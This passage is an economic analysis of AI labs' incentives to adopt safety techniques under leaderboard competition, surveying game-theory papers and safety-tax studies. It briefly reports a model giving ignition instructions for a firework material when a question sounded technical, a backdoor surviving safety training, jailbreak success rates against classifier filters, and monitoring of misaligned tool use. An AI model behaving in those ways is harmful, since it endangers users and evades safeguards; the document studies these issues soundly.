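A version with five firms is closer to a shared safety technique. It adds a limit on how many firms can use H before they start to take business from one another. When all five could use H without crowding, firms adopted it, and those that proposed deals did not do well. One lab's use of a training method does not normally stop another from using it to reduce incidents, so labs usually have little reason to agree to act differently from one another and instead need to agree to do the same thing.

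An outside institution can support either kind of agreement. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) models an institution with a limited budget per firm, which it can divide between rewarding firms for joining an agreement and making them keep it. When the whole budget went to compliance, rewarding firms that kept the agreement produced more coordination than punishing firms that broke it, at every budget tested.

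The paper's summary that rewards consistently do better is too strong, because this does not always hold when the budget is split. When H had a benefit of 3, rewards kept coordination close to its maximum until about 90% of the budget went to joining, while punishments worked best at around 60%. When H had a benefit of 6, spending more on joining reduced coordination under rewards, and punishments did slightly better than rewards over much of the range.

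These percentages describe firms that need to choose differently, so they are of little use for deciding how to divide a budget for safety techniques. The relative costs of rewards and penalties may also be different for labs. Ogbo and colleagues assume that a punishment costs the institution as much as it costs the offender. In the basic adoption game, an institution could make adoption dominant by paying each lab a little over $20.7 million to adopt. A penalty of the same size would have the same effect, and if both labs believed it would be enforced, neither would have to pay it. The institution would have to pay for inspections in either case.

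### Is it really a prisoner's dilemma?

Small changes in the assumptions can turn AI competition from a prisoner's dilemma, as people often describe it, into a different game. In a report for the research organisation RAND, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when it is a prisoner's dilemma. They model two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all economically and militarily important thinking. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk.

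Exactly one country gets there first and receives A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents catastrophic risk. The table gives a country's expected payoff, with an example in which A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%.

| Country's choice | Rival's choice | Expected payoff | c = 10 | c = 30 |
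|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 | 60 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 30 | 10 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 70 | 50 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 50 | 30 |

A country that accelerates against a baseline rival improves its expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 20 here. If c is smaller, accelerating is dominant and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, a country will hold back when it expects its rival to hold back. It will still accelerate when it expects its rival to accelerate, because the rival's choice has already exposed both to c. It is then an equilibrium for both to hold back and also for both to accelerate, so the countries have a coordination problem.

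The conflict disappears if accelerating makes a country less likely to be first, because each country then does better by keeping to the baseline, whatever the other does. Abraham and colleagues consider this unlikely for AGI, though they mention that accidents might provoke a public backlash and slow a reckless developer down. A similar case is easier to imagine for labs, because some safety techniques raise a model's score.

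A different model helps to separate what is doing the work. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, considers two parties deciding whether to let AI systems design their own successors. Going ahead brings a party a benefit of 1 and does expected damage r to both parties. If two projects do twice the damage of one, the result depends on r:

- At r = 1/4, both parties go ahead and both are glad of it.
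- At r = 3/4, both go ahead and each ends up with −1/2, when they could have had zero by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
- At r = 3/2, going ahead hurts a party more than it helps, so both hold back.

Conitzer also tries the opposite assumption, that a second project adds no further danger. With r at 3/2, it is now an equilibrium for both sides to hold back, and also for both to go ahead. Conitzer compares this to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one tenant is lighting candles anyway, the other is no safer for not lighting any.

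Under this second assumption, no value of r produces a prisoner's dilemma. If r is below 1, both parties gain by going ahead, and if it is above 1, they have a coordination problem. Abraham and colleagues also assume that a second accelerating country adds no danger, but they get a prisoner's dilemma because the benefit works differently. In the RAND game, a country gains from accelerating only by taking the lead from its rival, so if both accelerate, that gain vanishes while the downside remains. A party in Conitzer's game keeps its benefit of 1 whatever the other does.

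Ranking rewards work as in the RAND game. A lab gains about $40 million by refusing the technique when its rival adopts, and nothing when its rival also refuses, but in both cases it forgoes n, the technique's benefit apart from ranking. The prisoner's dilemma therefore fits when n is positive, smaller than the ranking gain, and available to a lab that adopts alone. The last condition might fail if customers and regulators blamed every lab for an accident at any one of them, because a lab might then get little benefit from the technique until its rival used it too. Suppose the benefit were $60 million each, but only if both adopted. Both adopting would then be an equilibrium, since $60 million exceeds either lab's gain from refusing. Both refusing would also be an equilibrium, so each lab would need to be confident that the other would adopt. Once both had adopted, neither would need the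 threat of a penalty to continue.

Whether labs cooperate also depends on how many times they face the choice. Abraham and colleagues point out that players can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by threatening to stop cooperating if another player defects, as long as they care enough about the future and do not know which round will be the last. AGI complicates this because its arrival ends their game, so cooperation is easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and if labs do well at the baseline pace in the meantime.

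Labs release models repeatedly, so they can make this threat. Suppose the $1,000 million is at stake at every release, n is $20 million, and each lab will adopt the technique until the other refuses it and then never use it again. Both labs will keep adopting if each values the next release at least 51% as much as the current one. This assumes a lab discovers a refusal before its next release. If the refusal stays hidden for two releases, the figure rises to 71%. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* similarly concludes that the longer a firm can hide its progress, the harder it is for rivals to restrain one another's pace of development.

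## When the technique helps one lab more than the other

Some safety techniques raise a model's score, and RLHF is the best-known case. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had crowdworkers talk to Anthropic's early models and choose between two replies at each step. Some workers picked the more helpful reply, while others tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful one so that the researchers could train against it. The resulting models were less harmful. Those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) also scored higher on standard language tests when the prompt contained no worked examples.

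A lab can use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make its models more helpful without also training them to avoid harm. Bai and colleagues found that models trained only on people's choices of the more helpful reply were far easier to provoke into harmful replies. A rival that copies RLHF to win votes may therefore leave out the safety training.

A newer technique ties the two halves together. Labs used to train models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, which made the wording of the request matter too much. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show OpenAI's o3 model giving full instructions for igniting a firework material remotely when the question sounded technical, then refusing a blunter request for the same information. Their method rewards each answer by

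helpfulness × safety,

with both scored from 0 to 1. A dangerous answer earns nothing however helpful it is, and a safe but useless one earns little, so the model learns to offer general guidance where it once would have refused or told all. OpenAI tested two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, using prompts from ChatGPT. The new version was safer on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, about as safe on openly malicious ones, and more helpful when its answers were safe. More helpful answers would probably win votes on Arena too.

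If a technique raises both labs' scores equally, the prisoner's dilemma can be reversed, so that competition for rank leads both labs to adopt a safety technique neither would otherwise have paid for. Suppose the technique adds 30 points to each lab's score, the gap between them is 100 points, and V is $1,000 million. The leading lab gains about $39 million by adopting alone, and the trailing lab about $41 million. Both will therefore adopt even if the technique costs each of them $20 million more than it brings in apart from rank. Each then ends up $20 million worse off than if neither had adopted, because their gains in rank cancel.

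### Why the gains can be unequal

If the leading lab's model already gives partial answers to risky questions, OpenAI's method adds little. A trailing lab whose model refuses many harmless requests has more votes to win back. Raman and colleagues include a related difference in their leaderboard model, where some labs gain more capability than others from the same investment but all face the same evaluation.

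The advantage can also go to the stronger model. In the experiments by Bai and colleagues, RLHF made small models worse at the same language tests on which it improved large ones. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, had already found that modest alignment methods helped larger models more. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) reports that training a model as an assistant makes its fiction more predictable, and that this side effect was smaller in the larger models of three open-weight families.

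Larger model size does not help with every safety problem. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) treats the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target as proportional to N^α, where N is the model's size or capability and α differs from one risk to another. If α is below 1, effort grows more slowly than size. Using public data on classifiers (models that sort text into categories), Canale estimated an α of 0.60 for the computing needed to hold successful attacks below 10%, so a model ten times larger would need about four times as much. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the estimate was 0.89, which was too uncertain to show whether scale helps. A backdoor, which is bad behaviour set off by a secret trigger, survived safety training at four of five model sizes when the training did not use the trigger.

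These studies compare models that differ several-fold in size, and the leading labs' best models may be much closer in size. A 100-point gap on Arena also doesn't show which model is bigger. So the research gives good reasons to expect unequal gains, but no rule for predicting which lab will gain more.

### A technique that narrows the gap

Suppose a university publishes a technique that adds 10 points to the leading lab's score and 50 to the trailing lab's. The leader again starts 100 points ahead, and the labs split $1,000 million in proportion to their win rates. These values are invented, and the table leaves out n, the benefit apart from rank.

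| Who adopts | Gap | Leading lab's win rate | Leading lab's reward | Trailing lab's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 64.0% | $640.1m | $359.9m |
| Leading lab only | 110 | 65.3% | $653.2m | $346.8m |
| Trailing lab only | 50 | 57.1% | $571.5m | $428.5m |
| Both | 60 | 58.5% | $585.5m | $414.5m |

Each lab does better by adopting the technique, whatever its rival does. The trailing lab gains about $68 million, and the leading lab gains $13 million or $14 million. But once both have adopted, the leading lab is $54.6 million worse off than before the technique existed. It adopts only because refusing would leave it even worse off, with a win rate of 57.1% instead of the 58.5% it gets by adopting.

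A lab's decision to adopt the technique is therefore poor evidence that the technique has been good for it. Unless n is above $54.6 million, the leading lab would rather nobody used the technique, and might oppose a common rule requiring it while using it in its own models. If n is $20 million for each lab, the leading lab loses $34.6 million overall and the trailing lab gains $74.6 million. The trailing lab gains enough to compensate the leading lab, but has no reason to, since it can adopt the technique without the leading lab's permission.

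If the stronger model gained the 50 points and the weaker one 10, both labs would still adopt the technique. The gap would grow to 140 points and the trailing lab's win rate would fall from 36.0% to 30.9%, so this time the trailing lab would be worse off than if the technique had never been discovered.

### When to adopt

A technique can also become cheaper to install as engineers learn how to use it, which gives labs a reason to wait. *On the diffusion of new technology* (Reinganum, 1981) models this choice with two identical firms that learn of an invention that lowers production costs. Adopting early takes profit from the other firm, but adopting later costs less. Each firm commits to a date in advance, and the first to adopt gains more from doing so than the second. As a result, even identical firms adopt at different times, and the earlier one earns more. *Market Structure and the Diffusion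 of New Technology* (Reinganum, 1981) extends the result to many firms.

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) drops the assumption that firms commit to adoption dates in advance. If one firm plans to adopt in June and being first is valuable, the other will adopt in May, so the first moves to April, and so on until going first is worth no more than going second. But if there is little to gain by adopting first, both firms may adopt late together.

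Ranking rewards don't fit Reinganum's assumption very well. Suppose two labs have equal scores and a technique adds 30 points to either. The first to adopt raises its win rate from 50% to 54.3%, and the second then raises its own from 45.7% to 50%. The gains are equal because whatever one lab gains in rank, the other loses. Identical labs would then have no strategic reason to adopt at different times. They could have a reason to both delay, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's late outcome, if each expected the other to copy it immediately and erase any lead.

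The lab that gains more from the technique has a reason to adopt it first. In the example above, the trailing lab would pay up to about $68 million to install it and the leading lab only about $14 million. *Technology Adoption Under Imperfect Information* (Reinganum, 1983) reaches a more extreme result, in which only the high-cost firm adopts an invention when two firms' production costs are far enough apart. A leading lab would also forgo the technique if it already had a good substitute and the technique added nothing to its score.

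Both labs may wait if they are unsure whether a technique works. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) describes models in which the first firm to adopt a technology finds out whether it works, and other firms learn from its experience. Firms race to be first if success is likely, but each prefers that the other try it if success is unlikely enough. A lab considering an unproven safety technique could wait for a rival to release a model that uses it. The lab might not learn much from the rival's score, because a new model usually differs from its predecessor in many ways at once and the score combines their effects.

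The evidence that firms time adoption with rivals in mind is thin. Hoppe cites Genesove's study of American newspapers in the 1960s, in which a paper was less likely to adopt offset printing after its only competitor had closed. But Karshenas and Stoneman found little sign of strategic timing in British firms' adoption of computer-controlled machine tools, where expected prices and firm size mattered more. Firms can also take a long time to adopt very good technology. The basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking, dates from 1949, but no big American steel producer adopted it until 1964.

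### When the leading lab owns the technique

Suppose the leading lab invented the technique and can keep it secret. Its win rate is 65.3% if it does, but drops to 58.5% if it shares the technique and the trailing lab adopts it. Sharing then costs the leading lab $67.7 million, and the trailing lab gains the same amount.

A licence can't create value out of this transfer. The leading lab would want at least $67.7 million for the technique, and the trailing lab would pay at most $67.7 million plus its own n. No price makes both labs better off if n is zero, but if n is $20 million, any price between $67.7 million and $87.7 million would. Publishing the method brings in no fee, so the leading lab would need to gain $67.7 million of value in other ways, such as a better reputation or easier recruiting.

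Sharing would cost the trailing lab much less. If it had invented the same technique, letting the leading lab use it would cost only $14.0 million, because the leading lab gains so few points from it. An owner's loss in rank depends on how much the technique helps the rival, and little on how much it helps the owner.

If the reward were winner-take-all, and ignoring noise in the scores, the leading lab would lose nothing by sharing the technique, because it would still be 60 points ahead. If its starting lead were 30 points, sharing would put the trailing lab in first place and cost the leading lab the whole $1,000 million.

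Secrecy also affects which techniques labs invent. *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation* (Katz and Shapiro, 1987) finds that industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations, but develop major ones only if they are hard to imitate. Similarly, in the ranking example, if the technique is sure to leak, the leading lab loses $54.6 million in ranking value by inventing it, on top of the research cost. The trailing lab would gain the same amount from inventing it, even if the leading lab copied it immediately. A leading lab may therefore neglect research on faults that are worse in its rivals' models than in its own.

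An outside inventor could sell exclusive rights instead of publishing. Each lab would then pay up to $81.8 million for them, because that is how much better off it would be as the only user than with its rival as the only user. For the leading lab, $68.6 million of this comes from keeping the technique from its rival and only $13.2 million from using it. If using the technique cost the lab more than $13.2 million, it would do better to buy the rights and leave the technique unused. Poddar (2025) shows that firms can have this incentive when they differ in efficiency and in how well they can absorb a new technology. With a fixed fee, the incentive arises when the innovation is fairly small. Open publication prevents a lab from buying a technique to shelve it, which is a good reason for universities and nonprofits to publish safety methods without exclusive licences.

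### What makes rivals license

In ordinary markets, firms license technology when doing so raises their combined profit. *On the Licensing of Innovations* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) studies two firms that can develop an innovation, license it for a fixed fee, and then compete to sell a product. The owner of a major innovation keeps it, because it can bring something close to a monopoly, which usually earns more than two competing firms combined. Equally efficient firms tend to license minor innovations.

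This consideration is missing from the ranking example because V is fixed. It would matter if labs with similar scores cut prices to win customers from each other. The licence described above creates $20 million of joint value, so if the narrower gap reduced the labs' total reward by more than 2%, they would jointly earn more without the licence.

Licensing can also save research costs. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) models two firms that must each complete two stages of research to win a prize. A firm that finishes the first stage can license its result to the other, which then avoids repeating the work. But the firms spend most heavily when both are in the final stage, so licensing also starts the most expensive part of the race. In the paper's simulations, licensing was more likely to be profitable when the prize was small, when extra speed was costly, and when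 the firms were impatient for a result.

A trailing lab that could reinvent a safety technique for $30 million would save that amount by licensing it, which makes a deal easier to reach. Sharing also costs the leading lab less if the trailing lab would reinvent the technique anyway. If reinvention would take half the period, sharing now costs the leading lab about $34 million instead of $68 million.

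Gallini and Winter (1985), in *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation*, find that the possibility of licensing encourages research when two firms' costs are close together and discourages it when they are far apart. When the gap is wide, the higher-cost firm may do better to license the other's technology than to develop its own. In safety research, a wide gap between labs could mean less duplication, but also fewer independent attempts at the same problem.

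In practice, Arora and Fosfuri (1999) note in *Licensing the Market for Technology*, established companies in technology industries often license to firms that may go on to compete with them. One possible reason is that refusing achieves little when somebody else will sell a similar technology. The same would be true for a lab with a safety method that several rivals had also worked out. Most of these models, however, assume that the owner can control who uses the invention and charge for it. A training method leaves few traces that could prove a rival had copied it, so a lab may only be able to publish it or stay silent.

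### Sharing in return for restraint

A leader might ask for something other than money. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states competing to build transformative AI, a breakthrough that would give the first to reach it a lasting advantage. Each state builds up ordinary AI knowledge through research. Any discovery might be the breakthrough, and research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states.

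The states can make a deal in which the laggard stops its research and the leader hands over one piece of older knowledge each time it makes a discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing. If the deal holds, the leader is certain to arrive first, the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

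Whether the leader and the laggard agree to a deal depends on the size of the gap between them. When ordinary AI knowledge is worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will give up the race with or without a deal, which Stafford and Trager call the Hopeless Laggard effect. When ordinary knowledge is worth more, the laggard will keep researching however far behind it is, and a deal may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large (the Goldilocks effect). In one of their examples, the states cooperate only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. The laggard prefers to try to overtake when it is one discovery behind, and the leader feels safe enough to stop sharing when the gap is three or more.

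Higher stakes can make agreement easier. When Stafford and Trager made losing the race less harmful in that example, the leader would not share however large or small its lead, because it had less to fear from a race.

A leading lab that wants a laggard to stay out of the race can sometimes do better by sharing knowledge than by paying cash. If the leader makes regular payments, the gap widens with each discovery until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader stops paying. A laggard that sees this coming will refuse the deal at the start. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to return to the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its word.

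Stafford and Trager compare their deal to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Several of those states could have built a bomb within a decade, so the superpowers had a reason to offer them something in return. The treaty's effect is less clear. Some studies find that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, but one of them also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

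A ranked lab would not accept the full bargain for one safety technique. The trailing lab in the example earns $359.9 million from its place in the market before the technique arrives, and it won't give that up for a method worth $68 million to it. Competition law might forbid such an agreement anyway. It is easier to imagine a smaller exchange, in which the leading lab shares each safety technique one release late, to keep its newest advantage, and the rival makes a commitment in return, such as letting outsiders test its models. The rival would risk losing later techniques if it broke its promise.

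### Safety methods that are also capability methods

Labs may have more reason to give away safety work than capability work. When a model can't solve a customer's problem, the customer can try another company's model and see whether it does better. Serious safety failures are rare, so a rival has trouble showing that its model is less likely to have one. A customer whose AI system does something alarming may therefore stop using AI altogether instead of switching. If so, labs gain customers from their rivals' capability failures but lose them from their rivals' safety failures, so they should want rivals to have good safety methods. Labs would also spend too little on inventing those methods, because much of the benefit goes to other labs.

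In the worked example, this means the owner benefits when its rival adopts the technique, which could offset the $67.7 million that losing rank costs it. Such a benefit is plausible for a method that prevents rare and frightening behaviour, but much less so for one that reduces needless refusals, since a customer can easily see one model answer a question that another refused. Yet Yuan and colleagues published OpenAI's method, which improves refusals as well as safety, so a possible loss of rank does not always stop a lab from publishing.

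Governments face a similar problem. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that some safety techniques, such as RLHF, have "capability externalities", meaning that they also improve performance. A country in the lead may refuse to work on such techniques with a rival that would gain more from them. Bucknall and colleagues consider shared protocols and ways of verifying claims about AI systems more suitable for cooperation. They also note that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The devices made accidents less likely, and the Americans could explain them without revealing sensitive weapons information.

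The techniques a lab can share with the least harm to its rank are often the ones rivals are least willing to use. A lab that shares a method that would raise a rival's score by 50 points puts its own rank at risk, though the rival will adopt the method eagerly. Publishing a method that lowers scores by 30 points doesn't hurt the lab's rank, but a rival won't use it unless its other benefits are large enough.

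## Differences in the cost and private benefit of adoption

Two labs can make opposite decisions about the same published technique, even if both would lose the same number of points by adopting it. One may have more customers who pay for safety, or a model that loses less from the training. In the basic game, these labs have different values of n, which is the benefit apart from rank, minus direct costs. The costs are easier to measure than the benefits, and several research groups measured them in 2025 and 2026.

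### Safety training for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Training a model to do this can undo its earlier safety training, so a lab may have to restore the safety afterwards. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how doing so affects a model's reasoning. The study trained s1.1-32B, an open-weight reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safer responses. One set of examples, DirectRefusal, used a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by an immediate refusal. The other, SafeChain, used long chains of reasoning. The table shows how often each version of the model answered harmful questions and how it scored on three tests of mathematics and science.

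| Version of the model | Harmful answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| After reasoning training | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| After SafeChain as well | 30.8% | 56.3% |
| After DirectRefusal as well | 0.8% | 32.5% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at these tests than before it was trained to reason. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7.1 points and removed only half of the harmful answers. Computing cost almost nothing in either case, since DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight high-end chips and SafeChain took fifteen.

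The same examples can affect models very differently. SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, by only one point. It lowered the accuracy of a third model, LIMO, by eight points, and LIMO gave slightly more harmful answers afterwards. Huang and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek model lost little because another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so their style of reasoning was similar to its own.

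*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) took this idea further with a method called OPSA. During training, the model generates its own answers. A frozen copy of the model processes the same answers with an extra instruction to refuse a harmful request or help with a harmless one. The training moves the model's probabilities for each word towards the copy's. These probabilities differ most in the first ten or so words, where the model either refuses or complies, so the training changes little else. Fu and colleagues tested OPSA on five models. In the table, wrongful refusals are refusals of harmless prompts, and the reasoning score is an average over five tests of mathematics, science and programming.

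| Model and parameters | Harmful answers | Wrongful refusals | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 65.9% → 15.4% | 1.7% → 6.4% | 51.7 → 48.0 |
| R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | 73.3% → 32.3% | 0.7% → 6.3% | 61.2 → 60.9 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 49.2% → 3.9% | 0.2% → 11.9% | 71.4 → 72.0 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 27.3% → 1.9% | 0.8% → 6.2% | 84.0 → 86.6 |
| R1-Distill, 8 billion | 54.8% → 8.8% | 0.2% → 4.1% | 73.0 → 71.8 |

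The smallest model lost 3.7 points with OPSA, compared with 12.7 when Fu and colleagues trained it on SafeChain. The larger Qwen3 model seems to have improved, but only because its programming scores rose. It did slightly worse on all three tests of mathematics and science.

Whether a technique has an alignment tax therefore depends on what is measured. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax on reasoning as any drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training. By that definition, the larger Qwen3 model had no safety tax, although it became about eight times as likely to refuse a harmless test prompt. A lab worried about its place on Arena would also care about those refusals.

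### Protecting what the model already knows

Other researchers try to stop safety training from touching a model's other abilities in the first place. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, call their version NSPO. A layer of a language model multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. Niu and colleagues fed the model 1,000 questions about common sense, mathematics and programming and recorded the inputs, K, that reached each layer. Safety training changes the weights by some amount, Δ. They removed the part of Δ that would alter the layer's response to the recorded inputs, so that

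ΔK = 0, and therefore (W + Δ)K = WK.

The layer then produces about the same outputs for those inputs as before, while the rest of Δ can still change how the model handles harmful requests. The protection is approximate because a Δ that had no effect on any recorded input could do almost nothing to improve safety.

In experiments, the protection cut the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer on HarmBench, a standard safety test, from 7.5% to 0.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 13.8% to 0.5% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Neither model's score on two mathematics tests fell by more than half a point. The protection made a training step on the Llama model 4.5% longer, but the step was still 22% quicker than with the usual safeguard, which penalises a model for drifting from its original behaviour.

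An older method, W-DOOR, made the Qwen model equally safe on HarmBench but cut its score on one of the two mathematics tests from 74.8% to 37.2%. Another, SafeRLHF, lowered the Llama model's score on the other mathematics test from 75.4% to 51.7% and made it less safe on HarmBench. The loss in capability therefore depends heavily on the method, and a lab that rejected safety training after trying W-DOOR might accept NSPO. But all these models are far smaller than the leading labs' best ones, and none of the 14 tests that Niu and colleagues used specifically measures wrongful refusals.

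### Filters on inputs and outputs

A filter needs computing power every time somebody uses the model, but it does not require changing the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each filter is a language model trained on synthetic examples, which Anthropic generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. One filter reads the user's request and another reads the answer as the main model writes it. The filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%.

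Anthropic then greatly reduced the computing its filters need. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already computes while writing its answer. The probe checks every conversation with almost no extra computing and sends suspicious ones to a larger filter. During a month of tests, it sent on about 5.5% of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The new system needs 3.5% of the computing that the first generation did. That would add about 0.8% to the computing needed to run the model, close to Anthropic's own estimate of roughly 1%.

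The improvement in refusals is less certain. The new system refused 0.05% of queries, which Anthropic presents as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues also ran their own version of the first-generation design, which refused only 0.073% of queries, and the drop from that rate is about a third.

Some monitoring still costs more. OpenAI checks for misaligned behaviour whenever its Astra model uses tools for outside customers, and *Exstill* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls the computing cost significant.

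### Converting the costs into ranking points

A drop in benchmark accuracy does not translate directly into Arena points, since visitors may never ask the kind of question that the model now gets wrong. A lab can measure the score effect better by having people compare the safer version with the original. If the safer version wins a share p of the comparisons, it has lost

400 × log₁₀((1 − p)/p) points.

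A version that wins 45.7% of the time has lost about 30 points, the score effect in the basic game, while one that wins 49.1% has lost about six. Roughly 500 comparisons would be enough to distinguish the first loss from chance, but the second would take about 13,000. A lab can therefore find out before release whether a technique would greatly hurt its rank, but may have to guess whether it would hurt it slightly.

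The test closest to Arena in these studies is AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. With NSPO, the Llama model's win rate fell from 96.2% to 93.2%, which converts to a loss of about 100 Elo points, while the Qwen model's barely changed. The Llama estimate is sensitive to small errors because each percentage point corresponds to dozens of Elo points when a model already wins nearly every comparison. The reported margins of error alone amount to about 40 points.

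The effect of refusals is easier to convert into Arena points. These estimates assume that refusing a harmless question always loses a comparison the model would otherwise have won half the time. If Arena's visitors asked the same mix of questions as Claude's users, the first-generation filters would have lowered a model's score by about 1.3 points and the new ones by about 0.2. OPSA could reduce scores far more. On one set of harmless prompts, it raised the larger Qwen3 model's refusal rate from 0.5% to 11.3%, which would lower its score by about 38 points if every question on Arena were like those. The prompts come from a collection made for jailbreak research, so ordinary questions would probably trigger fewer refusals.

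The new filters cost money but hardly lower a lab's rank, while safety training costs little but can lower it a lot. A trailing lab short of computing power could therefore sensibly choose safety training, and a leading lab worried about losing first place could choose the filters.

### Fixed and proportional costs

Some costs, such as fitting the technique into a lab's software and testing it, are about the same for every lab, however many people use its models. If this work costs $20 million, it takes 0.04% of revenue at a lab that earns $50 billion a year and 0.4% at one that earns $5 billion. Other costs, such as the computing needed to run a filter, grow with use. If both labs spend half their revenue on running models, a filter that adds 1% to that spending costs each lab 0.5% of its revenue, which is $250 million for the larger lab and $25 million for the smaller.

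This can reverse a decision. In an invented example, fewer incidents and happier customers are worth 0.6% of revenue to each lab. Subtracting the computing overhead leaves the larger lab with $50 million of benefit and the smaller lab with $5 million. After each lab also spends $20 million on integration, n is $30 million for the larger lab and −$15 million for the smaller. The smaller lab would therefore refuse the technique even without a ranking.

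Simple techniques may spread because their fixed costs are low. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that labs are more likely to use a safety technique with a low tax, which includes lost capability and the difficulty of implementation. Its proposed technique adds synthetic text to the data a model first learns from, so a lab needs no new algorithm.

Publishing a technique removes only some of the fixed cost of adopting it. The probe in Anthropic's new filters reads the internal workings of one model, so another lab would have to train its own probe and repeat the work for later models. Testing is also expensive. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the first generation of filters and offered rewards of up to $15,000. Testers later spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the second generation. A lab that copied the published design without this testing would save money but know less about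 how well its filters resist attack.

A small lab can have the highest-scoring model, and the fixed costs of adopting a safety technique then take up a larger share of the leader's budget than of its larger competitors' budgets.

### When only one lab adopts

Take the basic game again, with its 100-point gap and 30-point loss, but let n be $60 million for the leading lab and $20 million for the trailing lab, perhaps because the leader has more business customers who would leave after an incident. The payoffs, including n, become:

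| Who adopts | Leading lab's payoff | Trailing lab's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $640.1m | $359.9m |
| Leading lab only | $659.4m | $400.6m |
| Trailing lab only | $678.8m | $341.2m |
| Both | $700.1m | $379.9m |

The leading lab does better by adopting, regardless of what its rival does, and the trailing lab does better by refusing. In the only equilibrium, the leader adopts alone and ends up $19.3 million better off than if neither had adopted. Its rival gains $40.7 million in ranking reward without adopting.

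The labs now disagree about a rule requiring both to adopt, because it would give the leading lab another $40.7 million but cost the trailing lab $20.7 million. When n was $20 million for both labs, both wanted such a rule. A trailing lab that opposes one may therefore have an ordinary commercial reason, even if it agrees that the technique works.

The leading lab could pay its rival to adopt, and any payment between $20.7 million and $40.7 million would leave both better off. It might do even better by giving away its code and test results. If that saved the trailing lab $21 million in integration work, the trailing lab's n would rise to $41 million, just enough to make adoption worthwhile. The leader would gain $40.7 million from its rival's lower score and might spend very little, because it has already done the work. A lab thus has a selfish reason to help rivals adopt a technique that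 would lower their scores and to withhold one that would raise them.

If the values of n were swapped, the trailing lab would adopt alone and the leader would gain about $39 million by refusing.

### Who pays for safety

A lab's private benefit also depends on how much of a technique's value it can charge for. In Tsoy's model, the provider profits from making its AI safer only through the higher fees its business customers will pay. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates a fee with each customer separately. The customers then choose their own safety spending before competing for sales.

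The provider's bargaining power determines how much of a technique's value it captures. In a hypothetical case, a technique is worth $10 million to each of three customers, and the provider can capture half of that. It can raise its fees by only $15 million in total, so it will refuse to spend $20 million on integration, even though the technique is worth $30 million to the customers. The customers would be willing to pay the missing $5 million between them, but they can't, because the provider must choose its spending before it negotiates, and it negotiates with each customer separately.

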